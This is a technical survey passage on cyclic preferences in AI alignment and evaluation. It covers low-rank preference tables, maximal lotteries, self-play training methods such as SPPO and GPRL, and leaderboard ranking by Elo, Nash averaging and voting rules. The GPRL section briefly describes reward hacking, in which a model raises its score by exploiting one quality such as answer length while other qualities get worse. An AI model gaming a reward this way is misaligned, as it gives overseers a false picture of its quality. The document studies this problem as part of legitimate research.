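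The separation of quality from cycles is also incomplete. In theory, the embedding vectors must average zero, because otherwise their cross products contain part of the ranking. In the trained 2B "2+1" model, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), which has a length of 0.53. The length would be 0 if the vectors were spread evenly around the circle and 1 if they all pointed the same way. Subtracting the average from each vector after training, as in the earlier split into a score part and a cyclic part, would correct this. The subtraction removes a difference between two scores, which belongs with r(i) and r(j). The average should cover only responses to the same prompt, because the model never compares responses to different prompts, and an average over a whole data set may hide large differences between prompts. Without this correction, the size of the embedding part does not measure how cyclic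 the preferences are.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the embedding may have captured part of the ranking, but say the hybrid still predicts better, which is a fair defence of it as a predictor. Like Zhang and colleagues, they also used their model to train chatbots, which raises the separate question of what to train towards when preferences are cyclic.

### Estimating a whole table from few results

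A preference model can score a new response because it reads the text. Sports and leaderboard data may contain only a list of results, and most pairs have never been compared. Lee and Chen estimate the log-odds for every pair from such data.

They limit the table's nuclear norm rather than fixing the number of planes in advance. For a skew-symmetric table, this norm is twice the sum of the planes' sizes, ω. They choose the table of n players that makes the observed results most likely, subject to a nuclear norm of at most C × n. This allows a few strong planes and many weak ones, which is more realistic than an exact low rank. It also makes every local optimum a global one, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a poor fit. Earlier methods that fixed the number of planes had no such guarantee.

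When a step of the algorithm pushes the nuclear norm over its limit, the algorithm subtracts the same amount from every ω and sets any that would become negative to zero. In the earlier example of a champion above a cycle of 60% majorities, the planes have ω of 3.81 and 0.70, so the nuclear norm is 2 × (3.81 + 0.70), or about 9.0. To bring it down to 6, the algorithm subtracts 0.81, which leaves 3.00 and 0. The champion still wins, but by less, and the cycle becomes a three-way tie.

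Lee and Chen prove that, with high probability, the average squared error of the estimated win probabilities is at most a constant times

C / √(np),

where p is the rate at which potential comparisons actually take place, so np grows with the number of comparisons per player. Four times as many comparisons per player halve the bound on the squared error, which lowers the typical error by about 30%. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate for every table within the limit.

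The guarantee has conditions:

- np must be at least of the order of log n. With fewer comparisons, the players probably split into groups that never meet, and nothing connects one group's results to another's.
- Every pair must have a roughly similar chance of meeting. Lee and Chen can relax this condition, but the error bound changes. Public leaderboards, where popular models get far more votes, would need the relaxed version.
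- The bound applies to the average over all pairs, so a few pairs can still be badly wrong. If the table has an exact low rank and the strengths are bounded, an extra refinement step makes every individual estimate converge.
- The constants are unspecified, so the bound gives no error for a particular data set.

*Recovery Guarantees for Time-varying Pairwise Comparison Matrices with Non-transitivity* (2021) had already derived an upper bound on the error for low-rank tables that change over time when Lee and Chen described their framework as, to their knowledge, the first for intransitive comparisons with a rigorous error analysis. Lee and Chen's additions include allowing tables that are only approximately low-rank and proving that the rate is the best possible.

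In simulations with 500 to 2,000 players and one to ten planes, their method had a smaller error than the Bradley–Terry model in every setting. Its error kept falling as players were added, while the Bradley–Terry error hardly changed. The comparison favored their method, because they built the tables from random planes, which contain almost no overall ranking for a single score to capture, and gave their method the correct limit C.

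Real results are a better test. Lee and Chen used professional matches in StarCraft II, a strategy game, and men's tennis matches from the main professional tour. They kept 30% of the matches for testing and used another 20% to choose C:

| | StarCraft II | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the training data | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs that had met | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Chosen limit C | 2.98 | 0.43 |
| Correct predictions, low-rank table | 76.6% | 65.2% |
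| Correct predictions, Bradley–Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |

In StarCraft II, the low-rank table made almost a fifth fewer errors than the Bradley–Terry model. This is the strongest evidence here that several numbers per item can predict real results better than one. In tennis, the Bradley–Terry model did slightly better. Lee and Chen suggest the results differ because StarCraft II players can choose between very different units and strategies, while professional tennis players must avoid obvious weaknesses.

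The limit may also help explain the tennis result. It shrinks every plane, including the one that holds the ranking, so the method loses accuracy even when the data contain no cycles. Leaving a single score outside the limit, as in the hybrid model, would reduce the method to Bradley–Terry when the cyclic part shrank to zero.

Lee and Chen report that 70% of the triples in their fitted StarCraft II table violate stochastic transitivity. A triple violates it if it is a cycle, or if its strongest preference is not the one between the best and the worst player. If the strengths in a table were independent random numbers, 25% of the triples would be cycles and another 50% would violate it in the second way, for a total of 75%. By this measure the fitted table is hardly more orderly than a random one. The limit probably contributes, since it pushes the strengths of players with few matches towards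 zero, and the order of tiny strengths is nearly arbitrary.

The gain in accuracy is more informative, but it could also have causes other than cycles. Some pairs may have met in both the training and the test matches. A low-rank table can partly record the results of a particular pair's matches, which would improve its predictions even if the players had a perfect ranking with uneven margins. Accuracy on pairs that had not met in training would be a cleaner test.

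### Several orderings instead of planes

A language model's own choices provide another test, because researchers can ask it about every pair many times. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* does this with seven open-weight models and four sets of 50 items. The models had to choose the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice to a runaway car, the larger US city or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings.

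The researchers first tested whether any single score could explain the choices. They measured how far each table departed from stochastic transitivity and compared the results with simulated tables from single-score models, without assuming a particular curve. In nearly all cases, the departures were too large for a single score to explain. They remained significant for every model and task when the researchers fixed the wording and the order, so wording and order biases cannot fully explain them.

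They then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. For each choice, the mixture picks one of several orderings at random and applies its scores, or with some probability flips a coin, since language models sometimes refuse to choose. Because the mixture pools rankings instead of embedding options in planes, it can give each choice in a symmetric cycle of three a probability of at most two thirds. It predicted held-out choices better than a single Bradley–Terry model. They did not compare it with an embedding model, so the result does not show whether planes would have done as well.

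In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture put practically all its weight on one ordering. One of these was Gemma 4 31B on the runaway car. The first test had found that no single score could produce its choices, so something other than several orderings must explain why they depart from a single score. At the other extreme, the mixture used the equivalent of 4.9 orderings for OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations. Because these comparisons have correct answers, the orderings probably reflect different mistakes rather than different values. The count is uncertain, because in tests on simulated data the method recovered up to four orderings reliably but did worse with five.

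## What should a model be trained towards when no answer beats all others?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to give the responses with the highest reward. When preferences form a cycle, that goal does not single out an answer. In the cycle of A, B and C with 60% majorities, all three answers get the same reward, and which one the model learns to give depends on accidents of training.

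Uneven majorities break the tie, but the result isn't sensible. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. On average, A wins 65% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 35%. A Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their average win rate, so a language model that maximises its reward always gives A, although 60% of people prefer C. A ranks first only because it beats B so easily, even though the trained model never gives B.

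Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda rule, a voting method in which each voter gives each answer one point for every answer they rank below it. According to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), reward training always picks the answer with the highest Borda score if no penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

Borda count can go against a majority's preference even when there is no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats each rival by three votes to two, but red wins under Borda count with 7 points, against 6 for blue and 2 for green.

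A small language model trained on 2,048 simulated comparisons with these preferences learned to answer "red" almost every time. With green removed from the options, it learned to answer "blue". When the preferences formed a cycle among the three colours, it settled on green every time. A second copy, trained by playing against itself instead of maximising a reward, answered "blue" in the first two tests and gave each colour about a third of the time in the cycle.

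### A mixture that no answer beats

The second copy had learned an approximation of a maximal lottery. A maximal lottery gives each answer a probability, chosen so that a random draw wins at least half the time against any single answer. If p(i) is the probability of answer i, the condition is

Σᵢ p(i) × (P(i beats j) − 1/2) ≥ 0 for every answer j.

Germain Kreweras proposed the maximal lottery as a voting rule in 1965, and Peter Fishburn popularised it in the 1980s. It is also the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit an answer to the same prompt and the judge picks the winner. A player who draws answers from it wins at least half the time on average, whatever the opponent does.

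Rémi Munos and colleagues built a training method, Nash learning from human feedback, on this game in 2023. Instead of maximising a reward, the language model π solves

max over π, min over π′ of P(π beats π′),

where π′ is an opponent that looks for the model's weaknesses. Gokul Swamy and colleagues proposed a self-play version of this minimax approach in 2024, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues used it for their second copy. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also connects this line of work to Fishburn's lotteries. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is the maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent between two answers choose at random.

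In a cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the example, the win rates exceed 50% by 0.4 for A over B, 0.1 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A. A and B therefore get 0.1/0.6, or 1/6 each, and C gets 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. This mixture ties with every answer:

| Opponent | Mixture's win rate |
|---|---|
| A | 1/6 × 50% + 1/6 × 10% + 2/3 × 60% = 50% |
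| B | 1/6 × 90% + 1/6 × 50% + 2/3 × 40% = 50% |
| C | 1/6 × 40% + 1/6 × 60% + 2/3 × 50% = 50% |

C gets the most weight because only B beats it, and an opponent who submits B may face A, which beats B. A model trained on reward would always give A, which the mixture gives one time in six.

### The scale changes the mixture

The same formula works on other scales but gives different results. If we use log-odds instead of win-rate margins, the three margins are 2.197, 0.405 and 0.405. If we count only who wins, all three are 1.

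| Scale | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners only | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Win-rate margins | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Log-odds | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.730 |

Only the second row is a maximal lottery. The log-odds mixture loses narrowly to B, 51.9% of the time, but the loss grows as contests become more one-sided. If A beats B 99% of the time, C's share is 71% when computed from win-rate margins and 85% when computed from log-odds. As A's win rate against B approaches 100%, the log-odds mixture approaches C alone, which loses to B 60% of the time.

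In an embedding, the log-odds mixture's score against an answer is the cross product of the mixture's average arrow with that answer's arrow, summed over the planes. If the answers' arrows surround the origin, the mixture avoids losing to any of them only when its average arrow has length zero. With three arrows in a plane, only one mixture does this, but with four or more there can be infinitely many. For example, with four equally long arrows a quarter turn apart, an even split between either opposite pair works, and so does equal weight on all four. By contrast, Halpern and colleagues note that the maximal lottery is unique for almost any table of majority margins. Compressing the log-odds into a few planes can therefore leave more than one possible training target.

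### What the mixture guarantees

If one answer beats every other answer (a Condorcet winner), the maximal lottery always gives that answer. Otherwise, it uses only answers from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study which payoff functions Ψ preserve these guarantees when Ψ(t) replaces the win probability t in the game. They assume that no two answers tie exactly.

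- Training always finds a Condorcet winner if and only if every loss pays less than an even contest and no win pays less than one.
- Training stays within the Smith set if and only if, in addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2), so that a win and the matching loss cancel out. This result assumes that the payoff has no jump at t = 1/2.

Win rates and log-odds both satisfy the two conditions. The choice between them changes the proportions within the Smith set, but answers outside the set are excluded on either scale.

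The first result also means that if a Condorcet winner exists, a preference model can get the strengths wrong without harm as long as it predicts the winner of every pair correctly. A single wrong prediction can be enough to remove the Condorcet winner. Suppose D beats A, B and C 55% of the time each, while A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 90% of the time each. The target is D alone. No single plane can reproduce these winners. If a compressed embedding wrongly predicts only that C beats D 55% of the time, then B, C and D form a cycle, and the equilibrium becomes 80% D, 10% B and 10% C.

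A model trained on this embedding would give an inferior answer one time in five. The average loss is small, since D beats the mixture only 51% of the time. But training on a single score per answer would have avoided the mistake, because D has the highest average win rate.

The second result requires a preference model whose probabilities for "A beats B" and "B beats A" add up to 100%. Shi and colleagues point out that several models in practical use do not guarantee this. Suppose three answers form a cycle with 90% majorities, and a fourth answer, D, loses to each of them by 49% to 51%. If the preference model outputs 80% for the 90% chances and 5% for the 10% chances, and gets the rest right, a member of the cycle appears to win only 45% of the time against a random member of the cycle, while D appears to win 49%. The solution of the max–min problem is then D, even though D loses to every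 other answer. Embedding models avoid this error because their scores are skew-symmetric.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) had already proved both guarantees for win rates. According to Shi and colleagues, the paper also shows that a Bradley–Terry model almost never fits the pooled preferences if each person's ranking is completely random. Real preferences are much more orderly, and a table can be close to a Bradley–Terry model without fitting it exactly, so this result is weak evidence of how often reward training goes wrong in practice.

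Developers might want a model to reflect a split in opinion, for example by giving A 60% of the time when 60% of people prefer A to B. Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth payoff can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches such a target, even if preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model. If the payoff preserves a Condorcet winner, A is that winner and gets all the probability. Under such a payoff, the model mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others, so a minority of 49% may never get the answer it prefers.

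### Training by self-play

A language model can produce far too many answers for anyone to list them and solve the game directly. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), which Yue Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, approaches the equilibrium in rounds:

1. The current model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A preference model compares the responses with one another. Each response's average win rate is an estimate of its win rate against the current model.
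3. Training changes the log-probability of each response by η × (win rate − 1/2), where η is the step size. It does this by minimising the squared difference between the actual change and this target.
4. The updated model becomes the opponent for the next round.

With a step size of 5, a response that wins 60% of the time becomes e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%. Here are three rounds for the cycle with win rates of 90%, 60% and 60%, starting from equal probabilities:

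| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Round 1 | 51% | 19% | 31% |
| Round 2 | 59% | 7% | 34% |
| Round 3 | 55% | 3% | 42% |
| Maximal lottery | 17% | 17% | 67% |

The model first moves towards A, because A does well while B is common. Once B has almost disappeared, C gains at A's expense. Later B recovers because it beats C, and the cycle repeats. The model circles the equilibrium without settling on it. In a cycle like this, each round increases the model's KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) from the equilibrium. The equilibrium mixture wins exactly half the time against any opponent, so its answers gain nothing on average from step 3, while the rescaling always lowers their probabilities. Only the average of the models from all the rounds approaches the equilibrium.

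### Versions for embedding models

Zhang and colleagues adapted SPPO to their embedding model as General Preference Optimization (GPO). In step 2, GPO averages a response's log-odds scores against the others instead of its win probabilities, so its target is the log-odds mixture. A very one-sided win counts for much more than in SPPO, where a win rate cannot exceed 100%. Zhang and colleagues also drop the term that rescales the probabilities, arguing that it is close to zero late in training.

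Dynamic self-play preference optimisation (DSPPO), by Huang and colleagues, changes the preference model from round to round. Their hybrid model adds a single score to a cyclic embedding, and DSPPO weights the two parts differently in round t:

s_t = (1 + λ/√t) × (score part) + (1 − λ/√t) × (cyclic part).

λ is 1 in the main experiments. The idea is to teach overall quality first and the cyclic details later. In the first round, the score part has weight 2 and the cyclic part has weight 0. By the third and last round, the weights are 1.58 and 0.42. The convergence theorem relies on both weights approaching 1, but even in round 100 they would be 1.1 and 0.9. The model therefore trains on a game that is much more transitive than the preference model predicts.

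*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), or GPRL, keeps the planes separate during training instead of adding them up first. The aim is to prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting one quality, such as length, while the others get worse. Each update has four steps:

1. The model writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. In each plane, the method averages each response's score against the other seven.
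3. It rescales these averages so that they have the same spread in every plane.
4. It adds up the planes, using the weights that the preference model gives them for this prompt, and makes responses with an above-average total more likely.

A monitor also tracks each plane's share of the variation in scores. If the shares move too far from their starting values, a controller reduces the weight of the dominant plane and raises the penalty for departing from the original model.

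The rescaling in step 3 changes what the model learns. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and two planes with equal weight. A leads by 0.5 in one plane, and B leads by 0.005 in the other. The preference model favours A, but after rescaling both leads are the same size, and the method treats the responses as tied. The rescaling may help GPRL resist reward hacking, but it also means that GPRL no longer trains towards the equilibrium of the game defined by the preference model.

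### Results after training

Zhang and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained it for three rounds with each kind of preference model. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which an AI judge, here GPT-4-Turbo, compares a model's answers with reference answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. In each cell, the first figure is for a single-score preference model and the second for an embedding:

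| Preference model, method | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Change in answer length since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.12, 45.61 | 40.01, 36.06 | +9%, +28% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.20, 48.25 | 42.21, 37.74 | +10%, +32% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.92, 41.64 | 42.55, 39.45 | −1%, +22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.56, 41.54 | 40.37, 38.98 | +1%, +66% |

Compared with a single score, the embedding raised the raw win rate but lowered the length-controlled one in all four settings. Both rates were about 23% before training, and every method raised them considerably. The 8B embedding with GPO, which gave the longest answers, scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, compared with 8.03 before training and 8.26 with a single score.

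Zhang and colleagues suggest that an embedding may be better at recognising answers that address several sides of a question. It may equally have learned the bias towards length. They ran one round of a version of GPO that adjusts for length, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The embedding and the single score then had almost the same length-controlled win rate, 45.55% and 45.51%. But ordinary GPO had reached 55.66% with the embedding and 53.15% with the single score after one round with the same judge, and the adjustment did not make the answers any shorter.

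Huang and colleagues report better results for their hybrid model. With a 2B preference model, the hybrid reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with DSPPO and 43.00% with SPPO, a difference equivalent to about 14 of the 805 prompts. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the hybrid with DSPPO won 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for a single score and 42.1% for an embedding, both with SPPO. With an 8B preference model, however, SPPO did better than DSPPO on MT-Bench after two rounds (8.42 against 8.14).

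These gains are not clear evidence that modelling cycles helps. DSPPO strengthens the score part in every round and weakens the cyclic part, so the improvement over SPPO could come from giving cycles less weight. A run using only the hybrid's score part, with the same weights, would help separate the two explanations.

GPRL has the largest reported gain. With an 8B preference model, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51%, against 41.92% for a similar reinforcement learning method that uses a single score. Its answers were also about 18% shorter than the original model's, so training with an embedding does not have to make answers longer. GPRL's win rate fell to 44.21% with one plane instead of three, and it lost about four points when the planes were not rescaled separately. On Arena-Hard v2, GPRL scored 1.3% and the other methods 0.8–1.0%, a difference of two or three prompts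 out of 500.

Most of GPRL's advantage therefore seems to come from balancing several measures of quality. Several ordinary reward scores, rescaled in the same way, might do as well, but the experiments do not include that comparison. They also use only one starting model and one preference dataset.

### How close does training get to the equilibrium?

Zhang et al. and Huang et al. both prove that the average of the models from T rounds approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the remaining gap. The printed proof for GPO mishandles a constant in its last step, but the rate still follows from the theorem it uses (Freund and Schapire, 1999).

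The guarantee is weak for a realistic number of rounds. For updates like SPPO's with the best step size, the standard bound is that after T rounds, an answer's win rate against the average model exceeds 50% by at most √(K/(2T)), where K is the negative logarithm of the probability the starting model gave that answer. With three answers that start out equally likely, K is 1.1, and it takes 220 rounds to guarantee a gap of at most five percentage points. A 400-token answer might start with a probability of e^−400, so K is 400, and the same guarantee takes 80,000 rounds. After three rounds, the bound for that answer is above 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing.

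The proofs also apply to the average of the models from all training rounds, while the experiments test the latest one. Using the average would mean keeping every version and picking one at random for each answer. When preferences form a cycle, the latest model can be far from the equilibrium even after many rounds.

In practice, developers also penalise a model for departing from its starting point, and this changes the equilibrium. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. Without a penalty, the target is A every time. With a KL penalty of strength 1/η, A becomes e^(0.1η) times as likely as B. For η = 10, that makes 73% A and 27% B, even though there is no cycle. So varied answers from a trained model are not enough to show that people's preferences are cyclic.

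The penalty makes the problem easier to learn. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) study a model that chooses answers, observes which one a person prefers, and updates its estimate of the preferences. They assume that each answer has d known features, and that the log-odds of a preference (or a similar scale) come from a skew-symmetric matrix of rank at most 2r acting on those features. This is a low-dimensional embedding with r planes.

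They measure regret, the sum over T rounds of how far the current model falls short of the equilibrium against its strongest opponent. Their central result is that the shortfall in each round is at most proportional to the square of the error in the estimated matrix, so halving the error cuts this bound to a quarter. Without the penalty, halving the error only halves the bound. The penalty helps because it stops the strongest opponent from changing its strategy abruptly when the estimate is slightly wrong.

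| Method | Growth of regret |
|---|---|
| Always play the equilibrium of the current estimate | η d⁴ (log T)², or d² √T if that is smaller |
| Explore first, then fix the estimate | √(η r T), or r^(1/3) T^(2/3) if that is smaller |

These rates leave out a factor that grows when the available answers do not cover all the features well. The first method's regret eventually grows very slowly, but d⁴ is about 1.8 × 10¹³ for 2,048 features, a typical size for a small language model's internal state. The second method's rate depends on the number of planes instead of the number of features, so a low rank helps when there are many features and few rounds. Both bounds get worse as η grows, so they are weakest when the penalty is small and the target is close to the true maximal lottery. The assumption that the features are known is also strong, since preference models have to learn theirs from data.

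### Random answers, near-copies and judges

Halpern and colleagues see an advantage in training a model to mix its answers, because the target then reflects people's disagreement. If three readers rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, an equal mixture gives each their favourite a third of the time. But a user sees only one answer at a time and may get contradictory advice if they ask again. If the cycle is only noise in the judgments, the randomness does not represent anyone's disagreement. When developers know who is asking, giving each reader their favourite is better for all three than any mixture.

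Maximal lotteries are also less sensitive to irrelevant changes than the Borda rule is. Removing an answer that the lottery never gives has no effect on it, but removing one that it does give can change it drastically. In the cycle with win rates of 90%, 60% and 60%, the lottery gives C four times as often as B, but without A it always gives B.

Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy of an existing answer can also shift the lottery, however close the copy is. Suppose A beats B 50.1% of the time, so the lottery always picks A. Now add a lightly edited version of A that loses to B by the same margin but beats the original A 51% of the time. The three answers form a cycle, and B's probability rises from 0 to 83%. Language models produce many near-copies, so this is likely to be common. The damage is limited because the judges are almost evenly split on every pair in the cycle.

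Self-play usually relies on two AI judges, one that supplies the preferences during training and another that grades the result. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model trained by SPPO with a 2B single-score preference model won 42% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and 67% with GPT-4o-mini. That gap is about seven times the difference between the single score and the embedding under either judge. A preference model's bias towards long answers also changes the game's equilibrium, and an algorithm that finds that equilibrium exactly will reproduce the bias. Huang and colleagues checked their GPT judges against human ratings and against one another, and found them reliable. Maura-Rivero and colleagues raise a more basic problem that such checks do not solve, which is that people's choices between two answers may not show what they really value, and that the better answer can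 depend on the setting, such as a comedy show or a professional meeting.

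## How should AI models be ranked when results contain cycles?

A leaderboard that gives each model a single score always produces an order. If the results form a cycle, that order depends on which pairs of models were compared most often.

The Elo system applies the Bradley–Terry formula one game at a time. After each game it changes a player's rating by

K × (result − predicted chance of winning),

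where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the ratings settle when each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A fitted Bradley–Terry model meets the same condition. Given the schedule, only a player's total number of wins affects its rating, not which opponents it beat.

Suppose three language models form a cycle with 60% wins: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. One pair gets 1,000 votes and the other two get 100 each. The Bradley–Terry ratings, in Elo points above or below the average, are:

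| Pair with 1,000 votes | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, +30 | C, 0 | B, −30 |
| B and C | B, +30 | A, 0 | C, −30 |
| C and A | C, +30 | B, 0 | A, −30 |

The win rates are the same in every row, but each model ranks first in one row. When A ranks first, the ranking predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairings, because C beats A and B beats C.

Collecting more votes makes the wrong order look more certain. With 100 times as many votes in the same proportions, the standard error of A's 30-point lead over C would be about 2.5 points. A leaderboard would then show A clearly ahead of C, even though C wins 60% of their contests. These error bars measure sampling noise, on the assumption that a single score per model is correct.

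Entering a model several times has a similar effect. Balduzzi and colleagues take three agents where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, and add a second copy of C. The copy gives A another opponent that it usually loses to and B another that it usually beats. The average log-odds scores, which were all 0, become −1.15 for A, 1.15 for B and 0 for both copies of C. B now ranks first, although A still beats it 99% of the time.

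Adding copies of an agent can distort ratings even without a cycle. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) suppose that A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A has only a 63% chance of beating C.

If a single score per model were exactly right, adding copies of a model or comparing some pairs more often than others would not change the ratings, apart from noise. Leaderboard operators can test this by refitting the scores with equal weight on every pair, or with one model from each family, and seeing whether the order changes.

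### Multidimensional Elo and Nash averaging

Multidimensional Elo gives each player a rating plus cyclic coordinates. It updates both after each game, like Elo, and keeps the coordinates uncorrelated with the ratings. In a test on eight Go programs, adding one plane of cyclic coordinates cut the total error in the win probabilities (the square root of the summed squared errors) from 0.85 to 0.35.

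This improves the predictions but doesn't determine how to rank the models. A leaderboard that shows only the rating still gives an average over whichever opponents happen to be in the pool, and Lanctot and colleagues point out that people can still manipulate it by adding copies of models.

In the cycle among the three Go programs, AlphaGo's value version usually beat its policy version, the policy version always beat Zen, and Zen usually beat the value version. If each pair plays equally often, the policy version wins 65% of its games, the value version 55% and Zen 30%. Elo therefore ranks the policy version first, even though it usually loses to the value version.

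Nash averaging, also by Balduzzi and colleagues, rates models against a chosen mixture of opponents instead of the whole pool:

1. Put the log-odds of every pair in a table.
2. Find a mixture of models that no model beats on average. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
3. Rate each model by its average log-odds against the mixture.

Every model in the mixture gets a rating of 0, the highest possible. A 100% win rate has infinite log-odds, so it must be adjusted before the mixture is calculated. With the win rates that multidimensional Elo predicts for the three Go programs (72%, 98% and 55%), the mixture is 77% value version, 19% Zen and 4% policy version, so all three tie for first.

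The weights in the mixture are not ratings. Zen lost every game against the policy version but has more weight, because it is the only one of the three that beats the value version.

Adding a copy of a model does not distort the ratings here. In the 99% cycle, the two copies of C split the weight that C had alone, and every model's rating stays at 0.

Nash averaging can also draw attention to models that Elo ranks low. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) used it to choose test opponents from ten teams of simulated football players. It selected three teams, including team A, which Elo ranked fifth. Elo ranked team B first, and according to the paper, the ratings gave B a 62% chance of beating A, but B won only 40.3% of their games. However, the other 59.7% includes draws. If two in five games were draws and each counted as half a win, B's score would be about 60%, close to the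 Elo forecast.

The main weakness of Nash averaging is that a tiny change in the results can greatly change the ratings. In an example equivalent to one by Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C beats A 50.1% of the time, there is a cycle and all three tie for first. If A beats C 50.1% of the time, the Nash mixture contains only A, and B's rating drops by 1.5, or about 260 Elo points. Distinguishing a 50.1% win rate from an even contest by two standard errors takes about a million votes on A against C.

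Balduzzi and colleagues also applied the method to 20 agents and 54 Atari games, treating evaluation as a contest in which one player picks agents and the other picks the games that are hardest for them. The human baseline tied for first with the best agents. The researchers conclude that the usual average over games exaggerated the agents' lead because it included too few games that test distinctively human skills.

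Lanctot and colleagues object that this adversarial choice can discard most of the games, that it requires comparable scores across games, and that the ratings can change a lot when the set of agents changes. Balduzzi and colleagues partly agree, saying that Nash averaging takes control away from the user, who may have good reason to weight the tasks differently.

### Voting rules

Lanctot and colleagues treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents. Only the order within each task counts, so scores from different tasks don't have to be compared.

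In their example, three agents compete in five events. C beats A in three events and beats B in three, while A beats B in four. A and C each win six of their ten pairwise contests, so Elo rates them equally, although C beats both rivals. Some voting rules guarantee first place to an agent that beats every rival, and some also resist copies:

| Rule | How it works | An agent that beats every rival comes first | Copies don't matter | If two sets of voters pick the same winner, so do both together |
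|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Give a point for every rival ranked lower | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Count the rivals beaten by a majority | Yes | No | No |
| Kemeny–Young | Choose the order that contradicts the fewest votes | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Accept majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would close a cycle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lottery | Find the mixture that no rival beats | Yes | Yes | Yes |

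No rule that always names a definite winner can have the properties in both the third and the last column. The maximal lottery avoids this conflict because it returns probabilities.

For the Go programs, ranked pairs first accepts the policy version's win over Zen, then the value version's win over the policy version. It skips the weakest majority, Zen's 60% win rate against the value version, because including it would close the cycle. The resulting order is value version, policy version, Zen, which contradicts 60% of the games between Zen and the value version. Elo puts the policy version first, and Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie.

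Lanctot and colleagues compute the maximal lottery from differences in the number of votes. This is reasonable when every voter ranks every model, but in public voting the result again depends on how often each pair is compared. In the 60% cycle with 1,000 votes on A against B and 100 on each of the other pairs, the margins are 200, 20 and 20 votes, so the lottery gives C a probability of 83%. With win rates instead of vote counts, each model gets a probability of one third.

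To rank all the models, Lanctot and colleagues compute the lottery repeatedly. The models with positive probability form the top tier. The procedure then removes them and computes a new lottery for the rest to form the next tier, until no models remain. If D beats A, B and C, and those three form a cycle, D is the first tier and the other three are the second.

Such tiers show readers where the order is uncertain, but, like Nash averaging, they can change abruptly when a win rate changes slightly. In the example with 82% wins, a change of 0.2 percentage points in one win rate determines whether B and C share the top tier with A.

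### Should repeated prompts count?

The prompts on a public leaderboard are a biased sample, because popular topics appear many times and anyone can submit more prompts that suit a particular model. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats evaluation as a game with three players. Two players each choose a model and try to beat the other's. The third chooses a task and gets a larger reward when the two models' scores on it are further apart.

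Their solution is a coarse correlated equilibrium, which gives a probability to every combination of two models and a task. The probabilities must be such that no player would gain on average by committing to one choice in advance. A model's rating is the average change in payoff for a player who always switches to it, so it is zero or negative. Many equilibria may exist, and Marris and colleagues select the ratings as follows:

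1. Find the probabilities that make the largest of these changes as small as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the models and tasks that reach this largest value.
3. Repeat for the others until every model and task has a rating.

The result is always unique, and exact copies don't affect it. Suppose model X scores 80 on a coding task and 60 on a writing task, and model Y scores the reverse. Both average 70, and their equilibrium ratings are equal by symmetry. If someone adds three copies of the coding task, X's average rises to 76 and Y's falls to 64, but their ratings stay equal.

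On LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, averages and Elo gave almost identical ratings, and each ranked the models in a single order. On data from August 2024, the equilibrium ratings gave a four-way tie for first place between GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each of the four did well on a different task, such as code generation for Claude and summarising for Gemini.

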